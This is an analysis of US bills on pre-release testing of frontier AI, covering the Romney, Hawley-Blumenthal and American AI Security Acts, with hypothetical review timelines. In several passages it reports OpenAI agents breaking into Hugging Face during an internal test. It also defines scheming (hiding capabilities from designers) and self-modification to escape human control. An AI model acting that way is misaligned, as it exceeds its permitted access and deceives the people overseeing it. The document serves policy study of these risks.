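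Obernolte and Trahan have since moved parts of the draft into separate bills, but apparently not the testbed. The FRONTIER Act includes the audits and transparency reports, and the House Science Committee's summary of H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, doesn't describe an Energy Department testbed.

| Proposal | Models it covers | Who sees the results | Money authorized | How far it went |
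|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act, 2024 text | Mainly those that agencies use or may use | No rule for individual tests; Congress gets reviews of the pilot | None | Lapsed after committee approval |
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | Those that agencies use | Reviewers from government, industry and universities | None | In committee, June 2026 |
| Department of Energy AI Act | AI systems in general | Congress, through an annual report | $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly for building AI | Defunct |
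| Great American AI Act testbed | Foundation models that companies volunteer | The company and program staff for confidential information; others may get aggregates | None for the testbed | Discussion draft |

### A department that builds AI and judges it

The Department of Energy AI Act would have put one program in charge of both building advanced AI and evaluating its dangers. An official who found such models unsafe might have weakened the case for the program's own budget.

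The department has this conflict of interest even without the bill. In June 2026 it was preparing the first awards under Genesis, its program for using AI in science, and expected that hundreds of teams might take part, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The NNSA is also a potential user of the models it tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the agency's partnership with Anthropic as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments.

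Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory duties to a separate agency. The commission's weapons laboratories later became part of the Energy Department.

Supporters answer that the department's experience of building AI qualifies it to test AI, and that NIST would bring expertise in managing the risks. The first point is sound, because people who build models know a good deal about how they fail. How much NIST could contribute depends on the bill. The TEST AI Act and the Great American AI Act draft give NIST a real share of control, but the Department of Energy AI Act only required the Energy Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary. Even under Luján's 2025 bill, the Energy Secretary would determine what access NIST needed to the laboratories.

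The sponsors' praise for the laboratories is not independent evidence. According to Sen. Luján's office, he consulted the Energy Department and several laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos in his own state, while developing the original bill. Any careful drafter would have consulted them. But Luján and three of his co-sponsors also lead the Senate National Labs Caucus, which looks for legislation to raise the laboratories' profile, according to Sen. Risch's office (2025).

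The Energy Department's interest in promoting AI conflicts with its role in testing it, but the conflict is tolerable while testing is voluntary and companies do not need the department's approval to release a model. The main danger in that case is that a lenient test gives a company a favorable result to advertise. The conflict would be a much stronger objection if the department decided whether a model could be sold. Nothing fully substitutes for the department's knowledge of nuclear weapons, so the best remedy is probably to let its laboratories write and run the secret tests while another agency interprets the scores.

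## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024

In December 2024 five senators introduced S. 5616, which would have let a new civilian office in the Commerce Department block the release of a frontier model. Unlike the voluntary programs, the bill would have required developers to test their models and send the results to the office for evaluation. The Energy Department and the NSA would have helped design the test. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, but its text sets out a full procedure for blocking a release, with some important gaps.

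### Choosing a home for the oversight body

The bill grew out of a framework that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent to the Senate's AI working group on April 16, 2024. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to deal with extreme risks from AI. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried more about a single tool that gathered it for people without expertise.

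Under the proposed framework, a developer would notify the government before training a frontier model and obtain a license before releasing it. Licenses would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might qualify only for release to vetted customers.

The senators listed four possible homes for the licensing body:

- **An interagency committee**, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It could draw on each agency's specialists.
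- **The Commerce Department**, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control agency.
- **The Energy Department**, which has the supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets.
- **A new agency**, since the risks didn't fit neatly within any existing one.

They invited comments until May 17 (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). By December, Senator Maggie Hassan had joined them and they had settled on a mixture of these options. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside Commerce, partly staffed by other agencies. The sponsors didn't explain the choice in their announcements, but Commerce already housed the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), controlled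 exports of the chips that developers use for training, and received developers' reports under President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

The senators also dropped the duty to give notice before training and replaced the license with a power to prohibit releases. This was a large concession to developers because the December text required the office to act to stop a release, whereas a licensing system keeps a model off the market until the agency approves it.

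### Who would have run the office

A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce with national-security experience would have led the office. Eight departments and agencies, including the Energy Department, the NNSA, the NSA and CISA, would each have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could have hired up to 50 more people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment and pay. The bill authorized $50 million but didn't make it an annual amount.

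The AI Safety Institute would have kept an advisory role, offering developers best practices and technical help. This would have separated the people who help companies make their models safer from the people who could ban those models.

### Which models the bill would have covered

The bill set three conditions for a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The model had to be general-purpose or designed for outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be "accessible to users in the United States."

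The last condition is badly drafted. The public can't use a model that its developer hasn't released, so the condition, read literally, would exclude most of the models that the office was supposed to review. A court would probably have read it to include models intended for American users, but a law that carries prison sentences should be clearer.

The computing threshold had a different weakness. In its comments on the April framework, MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warned that such a threshold would become outdated. MIRI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, so a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and escape review. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to update the threshold quickly, but the bill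 only required the Commerce Secretary to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years.

### A test that developers would give themselves

The sponsors called the proposed office's main tool a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). The proposed office would have designed an evaluation for developers to run on their own models before release, then used a standard rubric to judge whether each model had sufficient safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It could not have required the evaluation to cover anything else.

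The test would have measured uplift over a "baseline risk", which the Under Secretary would have had to set as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to any covered model. A developer therefore couldn't have lowered its model's measured risk by showing that a competitor's frontier model already gave the same help, and the baseline wouldn't have risen with each new release. This is stricter than the 2024 government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the comparison included rival models already on the market.

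Self-testing saves the government a lot of computing and uses the people who know the model best. But those people also have a reason to find few problems. A developer could follow the instructions and still use weak prompts or poor tools. MIRI had argued in May that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, and had asked for external audits. The bill went part of the way toward external audits by requiring developers to provide any "additional materials" that the Under Secretary considered necessary for a review. That wording seems broad enough to include access to the model, so the office could probably have run its own tests, though it wasn't required to.

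Having developers run the test themselves would also have made it hard to use classified information. The Energy Department couldn't send classified questions to uncleared staff, and the bill made no provision for classified testing. The office might have borrowed the NNSA's experts and laboratories for a review, but the standard test would have had to rely largely on material that developers could see.

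Developers would also have had duties during training. The bill would have required the office to issue red-teaming standards for reducing the same five risks, including through the choice of training data. A standard might have required developers to remove certain papers on pathogens, for example. CISA, working with the NSA and others, would have had to develop or identify cybersecurity standards to protect model weights. Developers would have had to follow both sets of standards and report on their compliance.

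### One model from training to release

Suppose the bill had become law on January 1, 2025, the office had met its deadlines, and a company had then trained a model called Heron. The company uses a data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, the capacity at which the bill required owners to report a facility. If training uses 40% of that capacity, Heron passes the 10²⁶-operation threshold after about 29 days.

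| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | Deadline for Commerce to establish the office |
| January 1, 2026 | Deadline for the test, the red-teaming standards and the regulations |
| February 1, 2026 | Training begins, with the red-teaming and security standards in force |
| March 2, 2026 | Heron passes 10²⁶ operations |
| April 30, 2026 | Training ends at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations |
| June 1, 2026 | After running the test, the company sends the office its results and a notice that it wants to release Heron |
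| June 8, 2026 | The Under Secretary accepts the notice and starts a review |
| September 5, 2026 | Last day of the 90-day review period |
| September 10, 2026 | If the review took all 90 days, last day to notify the company of the result |

The company might not have had to wait until September to release Heron. The bill required it to test the model and notify the office before release, but barred deployment only if the Under Secretary had already prohibited it. No clause expressly stopped the company from releasing Heron on June 2 without waiting for a decision, though the office could perhaps have closed this gap through its regulations. A cautious company would probably have waited anyway, since launching a product and then withdrawing it is expensive.

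The bill did not automatically approve a model if the office missed its 90-day deadline. The sponsors' release promised "a presumption of approval", but those words do not appear in the bill. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If September 5 passed without a decision, the company could argue that the office had lost its power to prohibit Heron. The office could answer that Congress had set a deadline without attaching a penalty, and courts have often let agencies act late in that situation. The 90 days also started only when the Under Secretary accepted the notice, and the 2024 bill set no time limit for accepting it.

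An earlier delay, in writing the office's regulations, would have helped developers. Their duty to run the test depended on those regulations, so if the office had not finished them by June 2026, developers might have had no test to run.

The Under Secretary could prohibit Heron's release after finding that it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and would have to explain why. The company could then improve its safeguards and ask for another review. If it asked on October 1, the office would have until December 29. The company could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision, but this appeal was hardly independent because the Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior. The bill provided no appeal to a court, although a developer might still have sued on constitutional or other grounds.

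The bill proposed up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking any other requirement. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a federal court to enforce it. If people had downloaded an open-weight model during the review, none of these measures could have retrieved the copies.

"Deploy" meant giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the company's employees could have used Heron freely throughout. MIRI had also asked for evaluations during development, because a model can do harm before its release. The red-teaming standards applied during training but covered only the five listed risks. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the bill as a safeguard against "misalignment",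 meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The bill offered little protection against this beyond a study of unforeseen risks every two years.

### Chips, cloud computing and data centers

The bill would have required sellers of advanced chips, and cloud companies that rent out processing power, to follow "know-your-customer" standards when dealing with foreign persons. For each foreign customer, they would have had to collect a name, an internet address where applicable, the place of use and information about its real owners. They would also have had to identify and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

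These rules addressed a danger that a release review can't catch. A foreign group that rents American computers to train its own model doesn't need the office's approval, but a cloud company that knows its customers might notice the training.

The definition of a foreign person excluded any company organized under American law, even if its owners were abroad. A Chinese firm could have avoided these checks by renting computers through a subsidiary in Delaware. The rules also had no minimum size, so a small web-hosting company with one customer in Canada might have had to comply. The April framework had aimed only at large purchases and rentals of computing.

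### Why it stayed out of the defense bill

The bill's sponsors were well placed to add it to the annual defense bill. Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and King led its subcommittee on strategic forces, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024). The bill also covered only national-security risks. But they introduced it separately, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

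The Senate generally refers a bill according to its main subject, whatever its purpose. This bill would have created a Commerce Department office to regulate commercial software, chips and cloud services, while the NSA bills gave instructions to an agency that the defense and intelligence committees already oversaw. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) also reports that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's bipartisan road map of May 2024 left AI legislation to committees to handle through their normal processes.

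The five senators introduced their bill on December 19, 2024, too late to include it in the final defense bill, which the Senate had passed the day before. Romney, the lead sponsor, had told Roll Call in June that passage that year was unlikely "because we move as slow as molasses." AIP's bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), records only the introduction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

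### Arguments for and against

*CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws, argued that the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation." It cited the 90-day limit and the presumption of approval, but the bill's text didn't include that presumption and set no consequence if the office missed the limit. The claim about innovation is therefore weaker than the center suggested. The group's argument that Congress could use the bill as a blueprint is stronger, because the text answered many practical questions that the framework had left open.

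The narrow scope won some support outside the AI-safety groups. AdvaMed (2024), writing for makers of medical-imaging equipment, backed the April framework because it applied only to frontier models and would not cover the AI in scanners.

Much of the opposition predated the bill and concerned licensing in general. IBM told reporters in June 2024 that the government should hold developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause and leave the rest to the courts. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without making it wait for government approval. But it works poorly for the disasters that the bill addressed, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a lawsuit would come only after people had died. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security similarly warned, in a report that Roll Call quoted, that regulation would almost certainly come too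 late if policymakers waited for concrete harms.

Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, written after a 2023 Senate hearing, that licensing would burden smaller competitors and help China catch up. The bill's high computing threshold would have spared most small developers, but its definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tuned a covered model. A startup that released a fine-tuned version of a large open-weight model might therefore have had to take the whole test. The bill would have formally applied to any covered Chinese model available to Americans, but the office would have struggled to enforce a ban on a company with no American staff or assets.

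Both sides had reason to worry about whether a new office could do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a later federal proposal for compressing a "multi-year build" of testing methods into single sentences. S. 5616 was open to the same criticism. Commerce could have taken six months to open the office, which would then have had only six more to write a test for five kinds of catastrophe, the rubrics for judging it and the regulations to enforce it.

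## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

In September 2025, about nine months after the Romney bill lapsed, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, another bill to make testing compulsory. The Romney bill would have required developers to test their own models and allowed a government office to block a release. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the Energy Department would run the tests, on its own copy of the model if it wanted one, but could not block a release over poor results. A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully release its model.

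### Who must take part, and with what

S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose, so a weather model of that size would count. The Romney bill used the same figure, but its coverage also depended on what the model was for. S. 2938 defines a covered developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. It doesn't define "substantially modifies", so a startup that retrained a large open-weight model would have to guess whether the law applied to it.

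Covered developers would have to participate in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the department would have 90 days to set up. They would also have to give the Energy Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. The bill says this "may include" the model's code, training data, weights, "interface engine" (another undefined term) and details of its design and training, so the Secretary could also ask for much less. The training data could show whether the developer had left in dangerous material, or whether the model had been trained on the test questions.

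A developer that isn't meeting these duties may not deploy a covered model, that is, give anyone outside the company access to it. Publishing an open-source model counts as deployment, but internal use doesn't.

### Taking part without having to pass

Press accounts often described the bill as an approval requirement. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said that a model would have to meet the bill's safety criteria before release. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, said developers would submit their models for "testing and approval." It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

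The bill contains no safety criteria, passing score or approval step. It requires the program only to "offer" testing. If the department found that a model would help terrorists attack the power grid, it would have to report this to the developer, but the developer could still release the model immediately.

Ball's worry still has some basis. The bill doesn't define participation or limit how long the tests can take or how many requests the department can make. The department could insist that a developer isn't participating until the testers have finished, or keep asking for more material in the weeks before a launch. A Secretary who disliked a company could hold up its product this way without finding it unsafe, and the bill provides no appeal. Setting a deadline for the tests and allowing release after that date would remove most of this problem.

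The Act leaves approval rules to a later plan for permanent oversight, which the Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment. The plan would include standards, certification, licensing and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and the Secretary would update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

In *Review*, a post on a blog about security legislation, Coyle (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become an active one. Coyle also notes that the bill doesn't forbid the department to regulate, but this proves little, because an agency needs authority from Congress to regulate. The bill grants hardly any, so a licensing system would require another law.

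### A release 30 days too early

Suppose the program is running and a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. On May 1 the department asks for the weights and training data. The developer ignores the request, releases the model on June 1 and hands everything over on July 1. By then it has sold the model for 30 days while out of compliance. The fine is at least $1 million per day of violation, but the bill does not specify how to count the days.

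| What counts as a violation | Days | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The unlawful release | 30 | $30 million |
| The release, and separately the missing materials from June 1 | 60 | $60 million |
| The release, and separately the missing materials from May 1 | 91 | $91 million |

The last reading is possible because the bill sets no deadline for answering a request.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the penalty is high enough to hurt even the largest companies and keep them from treating it as a cost of doing business. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate of $1 million a day. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $820 million in 30 days, so a $30 million fine for that period would be less than 4% of its sales, and a month's lead over a competitor could easily be worth that. The bill sets no maximum, but it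 gives no guidance on how far above the minimum a fine should go or who would impose it. It also lacks the Romney bill's prison terms and its provision for the Attorney General to seek a court order.

If handing over the materials is enough to count as participating, the violation ends on July 1, before the department has tested anything.

The law's start would also be awkward, because the duties have no delayed starting date and would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. The text makes no exception for a developer that releases a model in the meantime, though a court would probably excuse the developer. The text also doesn't exempt models already on the market. Since "deploy" includes selling or providing access, a company might have to join the program to keep selling an old model.

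### What the department would look for

The department would have to try jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) at least as good as those it expects in the real world. Its red teams would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The testing would be "standardized and classified", whereas the Romney bill's take-home test could not easily have used secret questions. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations, presumably meaning that the evaluators don't know whose model they are testing. The bill doesn't specify how a developer without cleared staff would read the results of a classified test.

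The purpose of the tests is to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which means any of the following, or an attempt at one:

- loss of control over the system;
- weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do;
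- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets."

This list is much broader than the NSA's cyber benchmark, although it doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which would have to come under "weaponization." Loss of control includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Read literally, it would also cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200, so the testers would have to decide which failures were serious.

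Pre-release tests are poorly suited to measuring effects on labor markets and civil liberties. A laboratory can check whether a model does a bookkeeper's work correctly, but not how many firms will then dismiss their bookkeepers, which depends on prices, demand and what else the bookkeepers do. Harm to civil liberties also depends a good deal on who buys the model, such as a police force that wants to search years of camera footage. Evidence on both would mostly come after release, from economists and lawyers rather than weapons scientists.

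The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence," which the bill defines as a system that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds people in most domains and could modify itself to escape human control. If that seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization."

### The case for collecting data first

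Hawley and Blumenthal present the bill mainly as a way for Congress to learn about the risks of AI before regulating it. Senator Josh Hawley said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the testing would better inform Congress and the public about those risks. Making the testing mandatory helps because a developer with a worrying model has the most reason to stay out of a voluntary program. If only the companies with good safeguards volunteer, the industry will look safer to Congress than it is.

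The bill doesn't quite match this argument. It requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements whatever the tests find, which partly settles a question that the data should inform. Blumenthal also promised that the program would give the public the information it needs, but the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress and doesn't require the department to publish anything.

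Supporters included Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, called the bill a serious attempt at transparency and accountability, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the technical expertise the government would gain and the precedent of imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development. It also argued that a working domestic program would make the United States more credible in international negotiations, but wanted the later framework to cover how the government would deal with superintelligence built abroad.

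MIRI's main criticism was that the bill requires no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The Secretary could perhaps ask for materials before training, though, because a company can become a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run". But the company wouldn't have to announce the run, so the Secretary might not know to ask.

Because of this gap, the bill's ban on deployment wouldn't have applied to the sponsors' best example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in an internal OpenAI test. In September 2026 the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The department could have prevented the attack only if it had already asked for the model, noticed the problem and persuaded OpenAI to act.

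Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted by Biometric Update, considers pre-deployment testing important but insufficient, and would add a system for reporting harmful events after release. The bill defines an adverse incident at length but doesn't require anyone to report one.

### Keeping everyone's weights in one place

The most serious objection is that spies might steal the models from the government. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) criticizes a later draft with the same program. It points out that a model's weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive. It lists 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, the Russian SolarWinds breach of 2020, and a 2025 breach at the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

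A hypothetical example shows why pooling the weights is worse than making another copy of each model. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the department has a 2% chance of losing its copies, and the breaches are independent. Each model's yearly risk rises moderately, from 5% to about 6.9%, because a thief now has two places to try. But the chance that a foreign government gets all five models in the same year rises from about one in three million to at least one in fifty. Better security at the department would reduce that risk, but all five models would still be in one place.

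The foundation's examples are weaker than they look. The foundation itself says the SolarWinds intruders reached "business networks", and the department could keep weights on classified systems, which are much harder to reach. But the bill doesn't require this, and it sets no security standard for what developers hand over. A better reply is that the department seldom needs its own copy of the weights. Testers could use an interface for most subjects, or take secret questions to an approved facility at the developer's site. Congress could allow requests for weights only when neither method would work.

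Coyle adds that nothing in the bill prevents the department from sharing what it receives or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act. Public release is unlikely because that law already exempts confidential business information, but sharing within the government is a more realistic concern. H.R. 9363 would bar agencies from regulating a developer based on information it volunteers. S. 2938 has no such limit, and it would require developers to hand the information over. Demanding trade secrets on these terms also raises a constitutional question.

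### How well a computing threshold ages

A threshold based on computing has a great practical advantage because a developer can tell whether a model will cross it before spending any money. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the operations needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters (the weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A threshold based on dangerous abilities, like the NSA's, requires someone to test the finished model first.

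But training computation only roughly predicts what a model can do, and this threshold, like the Romney bill's, would weaken as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving about every eight months, the rate the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, it would halve more than ten times during the program's seven years. By the end, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 7 × 10²² operations and have no obligations to the department. The trend may well not last that long, but even half as many halvings would leave some dangerous models outside the law. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the bill doesn't specify whether the large model's training counts toward the small one's total.

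As companies spend more on computing, however, models well behind the frontier will also cross the compute threshold, and the department will have more models to test.

The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which normally requires votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Biometric Update sees this power as a way to keep the threshold current as the technology changes, but the need for congressional approval makes it a weak one. That requirement does protect small companies from a department that wants to extend its own reach, but letting the department apply a capability test to models below the threshold would do more to catch dangerous ones.

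### Ninety days and no money

S. 2938 authorizes no funding. The laboratories have secure computers and experts with security clearances, but 90 days is very little time to assemble them into a program that tests for risks ranging from sabotage to unemployment. The first plan for Congress would be due 270 days after that.

The Foundation for American Innovation would rather strengthen CAISI, which already has agreements with the developers and links to the laboratories. In April 2026, the foundation argued that CAISI's creation had settled the dispute over compulsory testing in favor of voluntary cooperation, and called the result a "healthy equilibrium." That arrangement looks less stable now, because within a few months CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments and lost its director. A statute would at least have made it harder to sideline the testers, whichever department employed them.

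### Copies, and the push for a vote

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day the bill was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action and only two co-sponsors, one from each party.

The program also appears in other bills. A December 2025 summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included it in her proposed national AI framework. Her *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes the fuller version of March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which keeps the program. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that draft has the same 90-day deadline and duty to hand over code, data and weights before deployment, and would also establish CAISI in law.

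U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, is a related but narrower bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on July 27, 2026. It would have the NNSA run a seven-year program that tests only for nuclear-related risks, the area where the Energy Department's expertise is hardest to replace. Utah radio station KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets.

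According to KDXU, the ATOMIC Act would cover only developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI during the past five years. Because this threshold applies to the company, a large developer would still be covered if it trained a small but capable model. A new company with a cheap and dangerous model wouldn't be covered until its spending reached the threshold.

In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their own bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

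Senate leaders were meanwhile discussing a different mandatory scheme, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under it, the Commerce Secretary, rather than the Energy Secretary, could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. They were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release, a power S. 2938 does not provide.

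By September 30, Hawley was concentrating on liability, arguing at a Senate hearing that companies should pay for the damage their AI agents cause, as other manufacturers do for faulty products. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Blumenthal dismissed the White House's voluntary accord at the same hearing, saying that companies could stop being "morally bound". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley's new proposal would also make users liable for deploying agents recklessly and allow criminal charges against companies that knowingly fail to build reasonable safeguards. As Hawley described it, the proposal would punish recklessness after harm occurs, without the government testing the model first.

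## The American AI Security Act of 2026

The American AI Security Act would have the government check models before release, whereas Hawley's liability proposal would deal with a reckless developer after its agents had done damage. Unlike the Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills, the act would give an intelligence agency the main role in that check. Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the bill on September 18, 2026, and introduced it on November 10. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA.

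### Commerce's rules and the NSA's review

The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would then review individual models. Departments normally have to publish proposed regulations and respond to public comments, so this system could be more open than the one under the June executive order, in which officials set the threshold in secret. But the security agencies would influence the rules, and a dispute among the departments could delay them.

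The regulations would need a more exact test than "the most powerful AI models", the phrase New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* uses for the bill's targets. They would also have to define "substantial modification", since developers would have to resubmit a model after one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers one approach, which is to count the computing a developer later uses for fine-tuning and other substantial changes toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the law. However, the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification matters, because a developer can use very little to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

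Developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Knowing the safety tests would let the NSA build on the company's testing instead of repeating it, which matters in a 30-day review. The NSA would need the deployment plans because a model is less dangerous when only vetted hospitals can use it than when it is sold to the public.

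The reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Both press accounts leave nuclear weapons off this list. If the regulations did too, the Energy Department would be responsible for that subject, which the ATOMIC Act would also assign to it.

Each review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, so the agency's power would depend on what it may recommend. If it could recommend only safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests to attack power-plant controls, the developer could install them and release the model. If it could also recommend against releasing the model at all, it could veto deployment.

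### Two reviews of one model

In this hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model called Osprey in early 2028, when the law and Commerce's regulations are in force. The dates below assume that the 30 days start once the developer has handed over everything required.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer gives the NSA access to Osprey and the required information |
| March 31 | The first 30 days end, and the NSA extends the review |
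| April 20 | The NSA finishes and recommends stronger safeguards against writing malware |
| May 12 | The developer finishes the safeguards and releases Osprey |
| September 1 | The developer submits a substantially modified Osprey that can work on its own for days |
| October 1 | The NSA finishes without recommendations, and the developer releases the new version |

The first release takes 72 days, although the review takes only 50. The 60-day limit applies to the NSA's review, but the developer also needs time to do what the agency recommends. If the NSA then wanted to check the new safeguards, the release would take longer, unless the rules counted that check toward the 60 days.

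The second review is shorter, and customers could presumably keep using the first version in the meantime, but repeated reviews could still become a burden. If a developer made a substantial modification every 90 days, it would have a new version waiting on review between a third and two-thirds of the time. That would give it a reason to combine improvements into fewer, larger releases, and testers would then have more changes to examine in each one.

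### Release by default

If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could deploy the model. In Osprey's case, that meant after March 31 if the NSA had neither finished nor extended the review, or after April 30 if the NSA had extended the review but not finished it.

This rule protects developers from an agency that doesn't answer. Under the Romney bill, a developer whose review ran past 90 days would have had to argue in court about what the missed deadline meant. Under this rule, the developer could plan a launch for the day after the deadline. Exporters of many encryption products already face a similar 30-day wait.

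The drawback of the deadline is that the public would bear the risk if the NSA failed to finish testing in time. Models with unfamiliar abilities are the most likely to need more than 60 days, since testers have to build new tasks for them. A dangerous model could therefore go on sale because it was hard to test. The NSA might avoid this by sending a long list of precautionary recommendations on the last day. If that counted as a completed review, the deadline would not help developers much either.

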